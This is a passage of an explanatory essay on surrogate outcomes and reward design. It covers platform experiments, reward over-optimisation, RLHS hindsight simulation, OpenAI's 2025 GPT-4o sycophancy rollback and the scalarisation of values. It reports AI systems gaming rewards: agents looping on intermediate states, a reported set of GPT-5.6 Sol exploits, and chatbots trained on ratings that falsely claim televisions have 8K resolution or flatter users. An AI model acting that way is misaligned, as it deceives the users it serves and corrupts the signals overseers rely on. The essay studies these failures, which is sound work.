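Platforms can check their surrogates far more often than doctors can, because they run so many experiments. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) draws on a one-day workshop where 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities pooled what they knew. Their typical problem is to use seven days of clicks, likes and return visits to predict how a change to a ranking algorithm will affect the number of daily users after six months.

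Most participants thought effects rarely change sign between the short and the long run. Sigerson and colleagues cite public evidence from Microsoft and Netflix. Microsoft could not find any experiment in which a statistically significant result later became significant in the opposite direction. The Netflix study, *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), compared decisions based on 14 days of data with decisions based on 63 days. The decisions agreed about 95% of the time across 200 tests of personalisation algorithms, which included 1,098 variants in total.

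That figure somewhat overstates how well the surrogate performed. About 79% of the variants had no statistically significant effect after 63 days, so always answering "no clear effect" would have been right that often. (The 14-day index found no significant effect in about 86.5% of cases, and two sets of results with those shares can agree at most 92.5% of the time, so the 95% must be a loose approximation.) The index did less well at finding changes worth launching. It identified 65% of the variants that showed a significant benefit after 63 days, and 79% of its positive results were correct. No variant it identified as beneficial proved significantly harmful. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is good enough, because running about 53% more tests would make up for the missed improvements, and two-week tests could allow up to four times as many. That seems right for Netflix, but the "late"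 outcome was measured only nine weeks after the change, as an average that included the first two weeks.

Longer experiments have produced reversals, and Sigerson and colleagues list several.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent only the notifications it judged relevant | Users spent less time on the platform at first | After a year they spent more time than the comparison group |
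| Facebook removed some quality signals from its ranking for a random group of users | After a month activity was higher by most measures, with about 0.4% more posts shown | After two years activity was lower |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower | After three weeks watch time was down 0.5% | After three months it had recovered and risen above the comparison group's |

In the second experiment, most of the effect came from switching off the signals that marked clickbait and pages full of adverts. All three cases concern the quality of what people see. The workshop participants expected reversals there too, as well as in games that press players for money and in some pricing experiments. If Facebook had trained a system on the first month's activity, the system would have learned to send more notifications and show more clickbait, and the company would have needed a year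 or two to discover the mistake.

How rare reversals are in general remains uncertain. The participants suspected that published work overstates how common they are, because a reversal makes a better story. But Sigerson and colleagues say that systematic public evidence is scarce, and that the experiments that run for a long time are unrepresentative. Teams usually end an ordinary experiment early if it has a very large effect, good or bad, and they are especially likely to stop obviously bad changes, so there is less evidence on how surrogates behave when a change does harm.

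An effect can change considerably in size over time even if its sign stays the same. For 21 months, the music service Pandora randomly varied how many adverts listeners heard. Effects after one year could be more than double those after two months. Researchers there also tried to estimate the long-term effects from ordinary records of user behaviour, without using the random assignment. They used several standard statistical methods, some with rich controls for differences between listeners, but the estimates were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign.

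### Learning the slope from past experiments

Because of results like Pandora's, the workshop participants preferred to learn the link between early and late outcomes from experiments rather than from ordinary records. If a platform has run 200 long experiments, it can compare each one's early effect with its late effect. Random assignment removes differences between the groups, such as free time, that would affect both outcomes.

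Comparing early and late effects across past experiments can make an early measurement seem to predict the late outcome better than it does. Suppose both groups in an experiment get the same product, but one happens to contain more heavy users. That group shows more visits in the first week and better retention after six months. Across hundreds of such experiments, the early and late differences are closely correlated, although nobody changed the product. Most real product changes have tiny effects, so much of what an analyst sees across experiments is due to this kind of chance. Bibaut and colleagues remove the bias by splitting each experiment's users at random, then measuring the early effect in one half and the late effect in the other. This works because chance differences in one half don't affect the other.

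Few organisations have enough long experiments, however. Sigerson and colleagues note that to learn the slopes from experiments alone, a platform needs at least as many long experiments as there are surrogates in the index. A few can still show whether an existing index works, and the participants agreed that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment. Many also found that an elaborate index rarely beat the simplest surrogate, the early value of the late outcome itself. For example, retention after a week is a reasonable guide to retention after six months. But some outcomes have no early value, such as whether a seven-year-old can learn independently at 17 or whether a research proposal led to a treatment. For those, an evaluator has to measure something different in kind, and the results depend most heavily on the assumptions.

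### What changes when training pushes on the surrogate

Platforms validated these surrogates on small changes that people had designed for other reasons, whereas training an AI system searches for whatever raises the score. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) tested a new surrogate on 123 past Netflix experiments. Netflix chose them because they resembled the future tests the surrogate would be used for, namely tests of changes inside the product, such as improvements to recommendations. Netflix has since computed the surrogate for 257 further tests.

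The difference matters even when the surrogate is nearly always right. Suppose one possible lesson in 1,000 gives pupils excellent exam results but teaches them nothing useful, perhaps by drilling the exact questions. An evaluator who checks 123 ordinary lessons has about a 12% chance of finding one, and will probably conclude that exam results are a sound surrogate. A training run that tries 10,000 lessons will find about ten, and training will make such lessons common because they get the highest scores.

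This is reward over-optimisation, in which, past some point, a higher score goes with a worse result. The equations for the surrogate paradox show why more training makes the problem worse. If b and b′ differ slightly, the error is small while Δ is small, but it grows in proportion to Δ, and training is meant to make Δ large. Athey and colleagues derive the general result that a failure of comparability causes little bias if the treatment barely moves the surrogates, and more if it moves them a lot. Training may also find actions with a large harmful d, since the score doesn't penalise them.

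Gao and colleagues' experiments, which showed this turning point, used a large reward model in place of human raters to supply the "true" score. When they generated many answers and kept the one with the highest proxy score, the true score followed a simple curve:

true score = d(α − βd)

In this formula, d measures how far the selection has moved the answers from the original model's, rather than the bypassing effect as before, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The true score rises until d reaches α/(2β) and falls afterwards. The curve comes from a laboratory setup, but the exploits that METR found in GPT-5.6 Sol four years later suggest that leading models can still fail in a similar way.

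Platform teams face a human version of the problem, which one workshop participant described to Sigerson and colleagues as "metric gaming". Suppose past experiments show that changes which raise activity on day 7 also tend to raise it on day 60. A team that wants a good day-7 figure can send every user a notification every seven days. The figure goes up, but the relation between day 7 and day 60 no longer holds, because it came from changes that made people want to return.

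One encouraging result comes from a system that did optimise against a surrogate. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020) worked with The Boston Globe to decide which digital subscribers should get a discount. They predicted long-term revenue from six months of payments and reading, and had an algorithm target the discounts to maximise that prediction. In an experiment with about 45,000 subscribers, this rule did about as well as one based on the revenue that later came in, and better than one that maximised short-term revenue. Yang and colleagues say they can rule out large losses from using the surrogate, though Sigerson and colleagues point out that the comparison had little statistical power.

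However, the algorithm had very few ways to go wrong. For each subscriber, it could offer $4.99 a week for eight weeks instead of $6.93, or do nothing. It couldn't write its own emails, change the newspaper or make cancelling harder. A language model that tutors a child chooses every word of every lesson, and many more of its options could raise a surrogate without helping the child. In their second experiment, Yang and colleagues kept assigning some offers at random so that they could notice if the relation between the surrogate and the long-term outcome changed, and update the rule. This safeguard would also work for a tutor, though slowly.

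### Whose late outcome it is

Even a perfect surrogate predicts only the outcome that somebody chose. The workshop participants agreed that platforms give priority to long-term business outcomes, and in most of the experiments above the late outcome is activity, retention or revenue. Facebook's notification experiment counts as a success because people spent more time on Facebook after a year. Some of those users may have been glad to spend that time and others may have regretted it, but the measure counts both as the same gain. Retention is some evidence that people find a service worth having, but it also rises when a company makes it tedious to cancel.

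The CAST investigators had an easier choice, since hardly anyone disputes that fewer deaths are better. Job training falls in between. Riverside's programme encouraged people to take any job they could find, while other counties put more effort into training. An index that predicts employment scores a dead-end job as highly as any other job, while an index that predicts earnings scores it lower. Athey and colleagues followed both employment and earnings, but a reward has to be a single number.

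This choice is easy to overlook because the weights in an index come from data. Athey and colleagues present that as an advantage, because the evaluator weights maths and reading by how well each predicts the late outcome rather than by somebody's opinion about which matters more. In the earlier example, maths counted for twice as much as reading because the late outcome was earnings. If the late outcome were satisfaction with life, reading might get the larger weight from the same records.

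Relying on early measurements can also change which projects people start. Cancer researchers favour drugs they can evaluate with short-run outcomes, according to evidence cited in *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (Bibaut, Kallus and Lal, 2024). An AI system that proposes research and is rewarded after one year would probably acquire the same preference, because a project that will succeed slowly can look like a failure at that point.

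## Human ratings given before the outcome is known

Developers have no old records from which to build a surrogate index for a new kind of research proposal, so they fall back on RLHF and ask people which of two proposals is better. The reviewers haven't seen what either proposal leads to, so their answers are forecasts, and the reward model learns to predict such forecasts.

If reviewers overrate fashionable fields, the system will be rewarded too highly for work in those fields. Even when reviewers know their subject well, training may reward the steps towards a good result as if they were the result. A system that writes to impress reviewers can also raise their expectations without improving the eventual result.

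### Means that become ends

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream while her AI assistant watches. Her choice looks the same whether she enjoys vegetables or dislikes them and eats them for her health. If she enjoys them, the assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes them, it should look for a healthier ice cream, because health is her terminal goal, which she wants for itself, and eating vegetables is an instrumental goal, which she wants because it leads to health.

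To make the difference precise, Marklund and colleagues describe the world as a set of states and give each state s two numbers. Its reward r(s) is what the state is worth in itself. Its value V(s) is what a person can expect to follow from it if the system acts as well as possible from then on:

V(s) = E[ sum over time of (r(Sₜ) − r\*) ], starting from state s

Here Sₜ is the state at time t and r\* is the best achievable average reward per step. (Strictly, V is the limit of a discounted sum as the discount factor approaches 1.) For the health-conscious Alice, a plate of vegetables has a low reward but a high value.

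A proxy reward r̂ conflates the two if it amounts to a mixture of them:

c × r̂ + k = (1 − β) × r + β × V

The constants c > 0 and k are included because multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change which policy is best. The number β (0 < β ≤ 1) is the degree of conflation. At β = 0.1, the proxy is nine parts reward and one part value.

Marklund and colleagues built a small example in which a little conflation leads to the worst possible result. Such conflation might seem harmless, or even useful, because rewards for good intermediate steps arrive sooner, which speeds up learning, and push the system to work the way a person would.

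### The three-state example

The example has three states, which can be pictured as stages of work in a research lab: searching for an idea (reward 0), running a pilot study (−1, because pilots cost money) and delivering a treatment (M). At each step the lab can try to move on or stay. While it is searching, an attempt to move on succeeds only with a small probability ε. Moving on from the pilot study always leads to the treatment, and after the treatment the lab goes back to searching.

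Suppose M is 20 and ε is 0.01. A lab that always moves on spends about 100 steps searching, plus one on the pilot and one on the treatment. It earns 20 − 1 = 19 about every 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step. A lab that stays in the pilot study forever earns −1 per step. These are the best and worst averages any policy can achieve.

Suppose the proxy gives the correct reward everywhere except in the pilot study, where it gives M/20 = 1. Under this proxy, a lab that always moves on receives 21 every 102 steps, or about 0.21 per step. A lab that stays in the pilot study receives 1 per step, almost five times as much. The best policy under the proxy is therefore to reach the pilot study and never leave, which yields a true reward of −1 per step.

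| State | True reward | Value (counting from searching) | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pilot study | −1 | 18.6 | 1 |
| Treatment | 20 | 19.8 | 20 |

The pilot study has almost the same value as the treatment because the treatment is only one step away, so even a little conflation does a lot of damage. With these numbers, any β above about 0.06 makes endless pilot studies the best policy, and the proxy in the table corresponds to a β of about 0.10.

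The trap also depends on good ideas being rare. With this proxy, staying in the pilot study is best only if ε is below 1/19. If the lab found an idea every 15 steps on average, a full cycle would take 17 steps and earn 21 under the proxy. The lab would then go on to the treatment, because it would earn 1.24 per step instead of the 1 per step it gets from staying.

### What the theorems cover

Marklund and colleagues prove that in this three-state world, for any minimum degree of conflation β, however small, the best policy under the proxy earns −1 once M is large enough and ε small enough. Their proof assumes that ε is below β/3 and M is above 9/β². For β = 0.1, this means an ε below 1/30 and an M above 900, although the example with M = 20 shows that the same failure can occur at a much smaller M.

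Another of their theorems concerns the standard way of learning a reward from comparisons. They assume that a person who judges a short stretch of behaviour counts the rewards along the way plus the value of the state where the stretch ends. The standard method assumes that the person counts only the rewards. Suppose a person compares two one-step stretches that both start in state s and end in states a and b. Her preference depends on

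[r(s) + V(a)] − [r(s) + V(b)] = V(a) − V(b)

but the method explains it as r̂(a) − r̂(b). With unlimited data, and enough comparisons to connect all the states, the learned reward r̂ equals V plus a constant. That is complete conflation (β = 1). In the lab, the system would then earn 18.6 for every step it spent on a pilot study. Marklund and colleagues prove that the best policy under this learned reward earns −1 for every ε between 0 and 1, provided that M is above (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²), which is only about 1.01 when ε is 0.01. If people compare longer stretches, the method learns some mixture of reward and value.

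The person in this proof knows where each state leads and its true value, and her choices are noisy only in the way the standard formula allows. So better forecasters wouldn't solve the problem, which comes from how the method interprets their answers.

The proofs of severe misalignment cover only the three-state world. Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever the most rewarding states can't occur often and some states with a high value but a low reward can. Long-term research seems to meet both conditions, since a treatment may come once in ten years while a lab can run promising pilot studies all the time. Marklund and colleagues leave a general theorem to future work, and they think their definition of conflation is too strict for real reward models, which are unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value.

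The danger also requires that the system can collect the reward repeatedly, as when an agent earns a score at every step of a long project or in every session with the same person. If a language model writes one proposal and receives one score for it, preferring the proposal with the higher value is right.

This has happened with agents in video games. Marklund and colleagues describe a 2018 study by Ibarz and others, who trained agents on Atari games with rewards learned from people. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The agent earned reward for being at the top of the ladder, so it stayed there indefinitely. Hand-written rewards have failed in a similar way. In a boat-racing game, an agent that earned points for hitting targets along the course circled to hit the same ones repeatedly and never finished a lap.

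Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Therapists often treat the disorder by asking a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for gradually longer periods. A reward model fitted to professionals' choices between transcripts would probably reward the one-minute exercise. Because the rewards end when a cured patient stops coming, the system could get the most reward by repeating that exercise forever. The company would presumably notice and correct this, but the system might then get stuck at another intermediate step.

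A partial remedy is to reward progress instead of position. Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 how to add rewards for changes in estimated value without changing which policy is best. A lab that stays in the pilot study makes no progress, so it earns no bonus. But the developer needs to know the true rewards separately, because the ratings don't provide them. Scoring each action by how far it falls short of the best one available also leaves the best policy unchanged, if the scores are exact. However, according to Marklund and colleagues, Knox and others found in 2024 that agents did poorly when the learned scores were only approximately right.

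### Improving the forecast instead of the result

A chatbot that gives advice can influence what the rater believes, unlike the system in the three-state example. For example, a customer may need a television with 8K resolution when the shop has none. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) scores the customer's outcome as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable product. The score for buying a suitable product is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so the maximum is 1.

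If the chatbot falsely claims that the cheapest television has 8K resolution and the customer is 95% sure that this is true, she expects a payoff of 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.90 from buying it. If the chatbot tells the truth, she buys nothing and expects 0. She therefore rates the chatbot higher at the end of the conversation if it lies, although her actual payoff will be −1. Training on such ratings teaches the chatbot to raise customers' expectations.

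Liang and colleagues distinguish two ways of valuing a conversation:

- foresight value = the customer's expected utility, given what she believes after the conversation
- hindsight value = her expected utility, given what a separate model of the world predicts

Both values depend on what the customer decides to do, but only the foresight value depends directly on her beliefs about the product. Ordinary RLHF rewards foresight value. (So does an approval reward, though there the developer chooses foresight on purpose.)

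In their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), a real or simulated customer makes a decision after the conversation. A language model acting as the world model then simulates the outcome, which the rater sees before judging the conversation. The simulated outcome has to be independent of what the chatbot said, which a developer can ensure by leaving the conversation out of the world model's prompt. The chatbot's lie about 8K resolution can still persuade the customer to buy the television, but the simulated television won't have that resolution. The rater sees that the customer ended up with the wrong product and gives the lie a low rating.

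Liang and colleagues argue that this works even if the world model is inaccurate, because the chatbot can't influence the model's errors. This is true of misleading claims, but if the world model consistently overrates a brand, the chatbot can still get a higher reward by steering customers towards it.

### Satisfaction and utility in the RLHS experiments

Liang and colleagues tested chatbot advice on what to buy in an online marketplace, which restaurant to choose and which online course to take. In each conversation, the chatbot had a table with the price and eight features of three options. The user could learn about the features only by asking. For each setting, the researchers collected 11,000 preference pairs, 10,000 of them for training. A large language model (Llama-3.1-70B) played the user, the rater and the world model, and the chatbots were two smaller models.

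When chatbots were trained on ratings from the end of the conversation, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell in all three settings. In the marketplace, one chatbot reached a satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its users had an average utility of −0.71. The training had taught the chatbot to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when they didn't. With simulated outcomes, satisfaction was only 0.41, but utility was +0.18. Utility was still +0.12 when the small chatbot model served as its own world model.

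The researchers then had 200 people try the marketplace with one of two chatbots. The participants received a requirement, asked questions, decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated hindsight |
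|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The ratings before the outcome hardly differ. A developer who collected only those would have concluded that the two chatbots were about equally good.

The gap is partly due to the design, because users could not check any claim before they rated the conversation. Most real shoppers can look up a television's resolution, but they can't check everything, and their ratings may not reflect that someone has influenced them. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports an experiment on persuasion by chatbots in which 2,012 people chose a book and said how confident they were that it suited them. Confidence was high in every condition and did not differ significantly between conditions. The persuaded participants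 may have chosen books that suited them just as well, but nobody could tell from ratings given before they had read the books.

### Simulated outcomes for distant results

The outcomes in these experiments were easy to simulate. A table listed whether a television had 8K resolution, and the human participants learned this right after they decided. None of them waited for a delivery or used the product for a year.

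No such table exists for a ten-year research project. Under RLHS, the world model rather than the rater would have to predict whether the project leads to a treatment, and the rater would then judge that prediction presented as an outcome. This might still improve on ordinary ratings, since the proposal's confident prose could no longer sway the forecast. But the forecast could still be wrong, and there is little evidence of how well even models trained on the outcomes of past events predict ten years ahead.

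Liang and colleagues also prove that ratings become more accurate as raters see more of what happens. The remaining error is at most a fraction γ^(N+1) of the largest possible difference between two policies, where γ is the discount factor and N is the number of steps of hindsight. This fraction is the discounted weight of a reward one step beyond the hindsight. With a year of hindsight, it is about 3% for a daily discount factor of 0.99 and about 86% for 0.9996. The bound assumes that the rater sees what really happens during that year, not a simulation of it.

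Liang and colleagues acknowledge that multi-stage processes may need simulations that adapt as events unfold. A simulator for an AI tutor would also have to predict how the tutoring changes what the pupil wants, and it is unclear whether it should measure satisfaction by what the pupil wanted before the tutoring or after it.

### OpenAI's sycophancy rollback in April 2025

Immediate ratings have since pushed a deployed model in the wrong direction. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this tendency to please sycophancy.

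OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's early assessment of why an update made ChatGPT more sycophantic. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and the update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, so the new signal probably increased the sycophancy. Changes to the model's memory and to how recent its data was may also have contributed. OpenAI reports no experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs signal.

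Before its release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests of behaviour, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, and OpenAI had to decide whether to hold the update back based only on their impressions. It released the update because the small share of users who had tried it in a trial liked it.

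That trial was unlikely to reveal the problem. In such trials OpenAI looks at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the model. If training has taught a model to earn more thumbs-up, it will look better in a trial that counts them, whether or not its advice has improved. The expert testers were useful because they judged something that the new reward signal didn't measure.

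OpenAI noticed the model's flattery within days of the release. By Sunday 27 April it had decided to change the model's instructions, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could respond this quickly because the flattery was obvious to anyone who read the answers. The harm from advice that sounds balanced but leads people into worse careers would not show up in the first weekend's data.

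Other evidence suggests that the problem isn't limited to one company or one update. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the AI could disempower people in ways they would later regret. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for this had a higher thumbs-up rate than the baseline. A reward model trained explicitly for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness also sometimes scored such answers above the alternatives. The researchers see this as a possible weakness of training on short-term preferences, but they point out that people may simply have a robust wish to defer. Thumbs-up ratings can't show which explanation is right.

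Immediate votes also depend on things unrelated to the advice, such as how the text is displayed, so a reward based on these votes partly measures those things. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) finds that users judged answers more harshly when the whole text appeared at once than when the same text appeared gradually.

### Asking the same people again

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement after the rollback, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term user satisfaction heavy weight. Three months later, *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) reported that OpenAI had changed how it uses feedback and was working on better measures of long-term usefulness, but did not describe the method or any results. OpenAI later claimed significant progress against sycophancy when it announced GPT-5, but a model that flatters less does not necessarily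 give advice that people will be glad of a year later.

One long-term signal that OpenAI mentions is whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly. This measures retention, so the cured patient in Marklund and colleagues' example would count as a lost user. OpenAI acknowledges that spending less time in the product is often a sign that the product worked.

A more direct approach is to ask the same person to rate the same answer again after she has acted on it. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension called BITE to do this. When a user talks to a chatbot about travel, shopping, homework or one of six other topics, the extension prompts her for a rating. It then checks for an email, such as a hotel booking, that is on the same topic and shares many words with the conversation. When one arrives, it shows her the old conversation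 and asks whether she would now rate it differently.

Eight people used BITE for two weeks. They rated 71 of 182 recorded conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. Their trust in the answer changed in 40 of the 71 and fell in 32 of those 40. Accuracy ratings changed in 23 conversations and fell in 20 of them, while clarity ratings changed in 29 and fell in all of them. Relevance ratings changed most often, in 54 conversations, but rose in 18 of them.

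One participant confidently passed on ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy to colleagues, then lowered her rating after one of them replied that the policy had been repealed. Another participant read several papers after a conversation about a school project and raised his rating.

The evidence for a general decline is weak. Only the change in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045), and it would not be after a standard correction for testing five kinds of rating. About 69% of the conversations were about homework, where little depends on what happens years later. The follow-up questions may also have changed people's attitudes, since one participant became more sceptical of praise from chatbots because the surveys kept asking about it. Gebreegziabher and colleagues add that they can't separate better judgement from hindsight bias, the tendency to believe an outcome was obvious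 all along once it is known.

In other cases ratings hold up. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) tested a single chatbot session for people in distress after a separation. That day, 61.7% of those who used the chatbot reported a sudden insight, compared with 19.3% of a control group that only filled in surveys. A week later, the figures among those who responded were 55.7% and 22.8%. The RLHS study found both patterns. Once people knew the outcome, their average rating of the chatbot trained on immediate feedback fell by more than a point, while their rating of the other chatbot stayed the same. So ratings probably fall because people discover that their first impression was wrong, not just because time has passed. A large fall is a useful warning that a system has learned to impress people.

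All these intervals are short. Gebreegziabher and colleagues call for studies over weeks or months, because the results of career and financial decisions take longer than two weeks to appear. A developer could treat the first rating as a surrogate, ask a random sample of users again after six months, and learn from their answers which kinds of conversation users rate lower over time.

The sample would have to include people who have stopped using the product, and they are the hardest to reach. For example, a company might ask 1,000 users for ratings when half of them regret following the advice. If 40% of the satisfied users answer but only 20% of the dissatisfied ones do, the company receives 200 good ratings and 100 bad ones, and concludes that two thirds of its users are satisfied. Outside events also add noise to late ratings, because a user whose shop failed in a recession may give sound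 advice a low rating.

By then the developer may have replaced the model that gave the advice, but a reward model trained on the late ratings could still score a new model's answers to similar questions.

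## Reducing several values to one number

A company that asks its users for a second rating after six months still has to turn the answers into a reward. Suppose an AI tutor has raised a pupil's exam results but left her less willing to work on her own. The training algorithm needs one number for both effects, so somebody has to decide how many exam points make up for a given loss of independence. This step is called scalarisation, and it usually means taking a weighted sum.

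### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, thinks one number is enough in principle. His reward hypothesis holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which Sutton co-wrote, goes further and suggests that intelligence itself serves to maximise reward. The paper's example is an agent that earns a point for every round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, the agent might have to learn about tides, persuade people to help and build a company.

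Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied in *Scalar reward is not enough*. They accept that an agent could acquire knowledge or learn to imitate by maximising one number. But they find the pebble collector uncomfortably close to the thought experiment in which a superintelligent system uses up the world's resources to make paperclips. They agree with Silver and colleagues that one number can represent a weighted combination of objectives, but argue that no weighted sum can select certain compromises. Evolution selected only for reproduction, yet it produced animals with separate drives for food, water and company. An AI agent might develop separate objectives in the same way, but Vamplew and colleagues think it is more practical for designers to build them in.

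In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) work out what a person's preferences must be like for the hypothesis to hold, without confirming or refuting it. They prove that a Markov reward, which depends only on the agent's latest experience, exists exactly when the preferences meet five conditions. The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice.

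| Condition | In plain words | For goals that span years |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two courses of events, the person prefers one or finds them equally good | Doubtful: a board may have no view on whether a cure in 20 years beats a modest test now |
| Transitivity | Anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C | Reasonable for one person at one time, less so if people change between judgements |
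| Independence | If each option comes with the same chance of getting some third thing instead, the preference stays the same | Fails for some goals with a required minimum |
| Continuity | If A beats B and B beats C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | Fails if one value has absolute priority |
| Temporal γ-indifference | The same experience, put before two different futures, multiplies the gap between them by a factor that depends only on that experience | Fails if the past changes what later events are worth |

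The last condition is the least familiar and probably the most doubtful over a long period. Suppose a school wants each pupil to spend one term on maths and one on music, in either order. In the second term, music must earn a higher reward than maths for pupils who began with maths, and a lower one for pupils who began with music. A reward that depends only on the current term can't do both. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that there are tasks of this kind that no Markov reward can express.

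The school can fix this by recording what each pupil did in the first term and letting the reward depend on that record. Bowling and colleagues show that this works in general. If only the first four conditions hold, the change in the worth of the whole history at each step is still a suitable reward. The history is one word long for two school terms but may include every lesson for ten years of tutoring, and they note that a system with limited memory may be unable to compute such a reward.

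Their proof also depends on counting one policy as better than another if, from some date on, its results are always preferable. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) points out that until then the preference may swing back and forth, possibly for a long time. A research programme could look worse than its rival after five years, better after ten and worse again after fifteen. The theory permits this but doesn't specify which year a funder should use to compare them.

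Other researchers are more critical of the reward hypothesis. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) list it among the *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that a single Markov reward can't express most tasks in three classes: tasks with several objectives, tasks where risk matters, and tasks that concern what remains possible, such as leaving a pupil free to change course later. Having many goals doesn't by itself rule out a single reward, however. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) observes that a fixed formula can combine an animal's drives into one number, even if their weights depend on the situation. Some goals are a problem because of their form, especially those that require a minimum.

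### What a weighted sum can't choose

Suppose a school can pick one of three tutoring plans and scores each on exam results and independence. The plans score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). A weighted sum gives exam results a weight w between 0 and 1, and independence the rest:

score = w × exam results + (1 − w) × independence

The three plans then score 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. Whatever w is, either 10w or 10(1 − w) is at least 5, so the third plan never scores highest. But parents who want their child to have some of both values would choose it. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) uses the term convex hull for the options that are best under some set of weights. The third plan is not in it, although neither of the other plans beats it on both values.

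Whether this is a defect depends on whether the school can average results over many pupils. If it gives half of 100 pupils the first plan and half the second, the average is (5, 5), which beats (4, 4) on both values. A funder with many grants could reasonably split them the same way. For a single child, though, a coin toss between the two plans still gives 10 on one value and 0 on the other. The weighted sum also doesn't favour splitting pupils between the plans. At w = 0.5 the first two plans tie, and at w = 0.51 the highest score comes from giving every pupil the exam plan.

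A single number can rank the compromise first if it isn't a weighted sum. If the score adds the square roots of the two values, the first two plans score √10 + √0 = 3.2 and the third scores √4 + √4 = 4. So the example is evidence against weighted sums, which Silver and colleagues had in mind, but not against single numbers in general. However, with square roots, a lesson that adds one point of independence raises the score more for a pupil who has none than for one who has nine, so calculating the reward requires tracking both totals for as long as the tutoring lasts.

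### Thresholds, strict priority and the worst score

Several other rules avoid the weighted sum, and each has its own awkward cases.

| Rule | Choice among the three plans | Awkward case |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold: at least 3 on both values, then the highest total | (4, 4) | Prefers (3, 3) to (100, 2.9) |
| Strict priority: exam results first, independence only to break ties | (10, 0) | Prefers (10, 0) to (9.9, 100) |
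| Worst score: the plan whose lower score is highest | (4, 4) | Prefers (4, 4) to (100, 3.9) |
| Vector: keep both scores separate | None until somebody chooses | Somebody still has to choose |

People often use thresholds when they talk about long-term goals ("good results, as long as she stays healthy"). But if the minimum applies to an average, preferences can flip in a way that breaks the independence condition. Bowling and colleagues give an abstract example that can be adapted to schools. Suppose a school wants the highest exam gain that keeps average well-being at zero or above. A gentle plan has an exam gain of 4 and well-being of +1, and a harsh plan has 10 and −1. The school prefers the gentle plan because the harsh one breaks the rule. Now suppose each plan will reach only half the pupils, while the rest get a holiday programme with an exam gain of 0 and well-being of +1. The averages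 become (2, +1) with the gentle plan and (5, 0) with the harsh one. Both are now allowed, so the school switches to the harsh plan, even though nothing has changed for the pupils who get it. A minimum for each pupil would avoid this but would be harder to check.

Under strict priority, a lower-ranked value only breaks ties, so it rarely counts, because two plans rarely tie exactly on a finely measured score. Vamplew and colleagues point out that no single number can reproduce strict priority exactly, but developers can get close when scores are bounded. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) describes training for AI search agents in which the main reward, between 0 and 1, measures the quality of the final answer, and a bonus of at most 0.25 rewards progress in finding the right documents. A perfect answer therefore always outranks a worthless one, even if the worthless one came from a better search,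 but the bonus can reverse the order of two answers whose main rewards differ by less than 0.25.

Setting the reward equal to the lowest score protects whichever value is doing worst, but the scores need a common scale. Somebody has to decide that a 4 on independence is as bad as a 4 on exams, which is much the same judgement as choosing weights. This method also gives the most influence to whichever value is hardest to measure, since a noisy score is often the lowest by chance.

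Vamplew and colleagues favour keeping the values separate. Their system learns a set of policies, each best for different priorities, and an overseer picks one, reviews the results and switches if necessary. A school that came to care more about independence could change policies without training the tutor again. The overseer could also check how much the system gave up in exam results for independence, which a single total would not show. But learning many policies takes more computation, and with ten values instead of two, nearly every option is best at something, so the set may be too large for anyone to examine.

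### One reward model for many people

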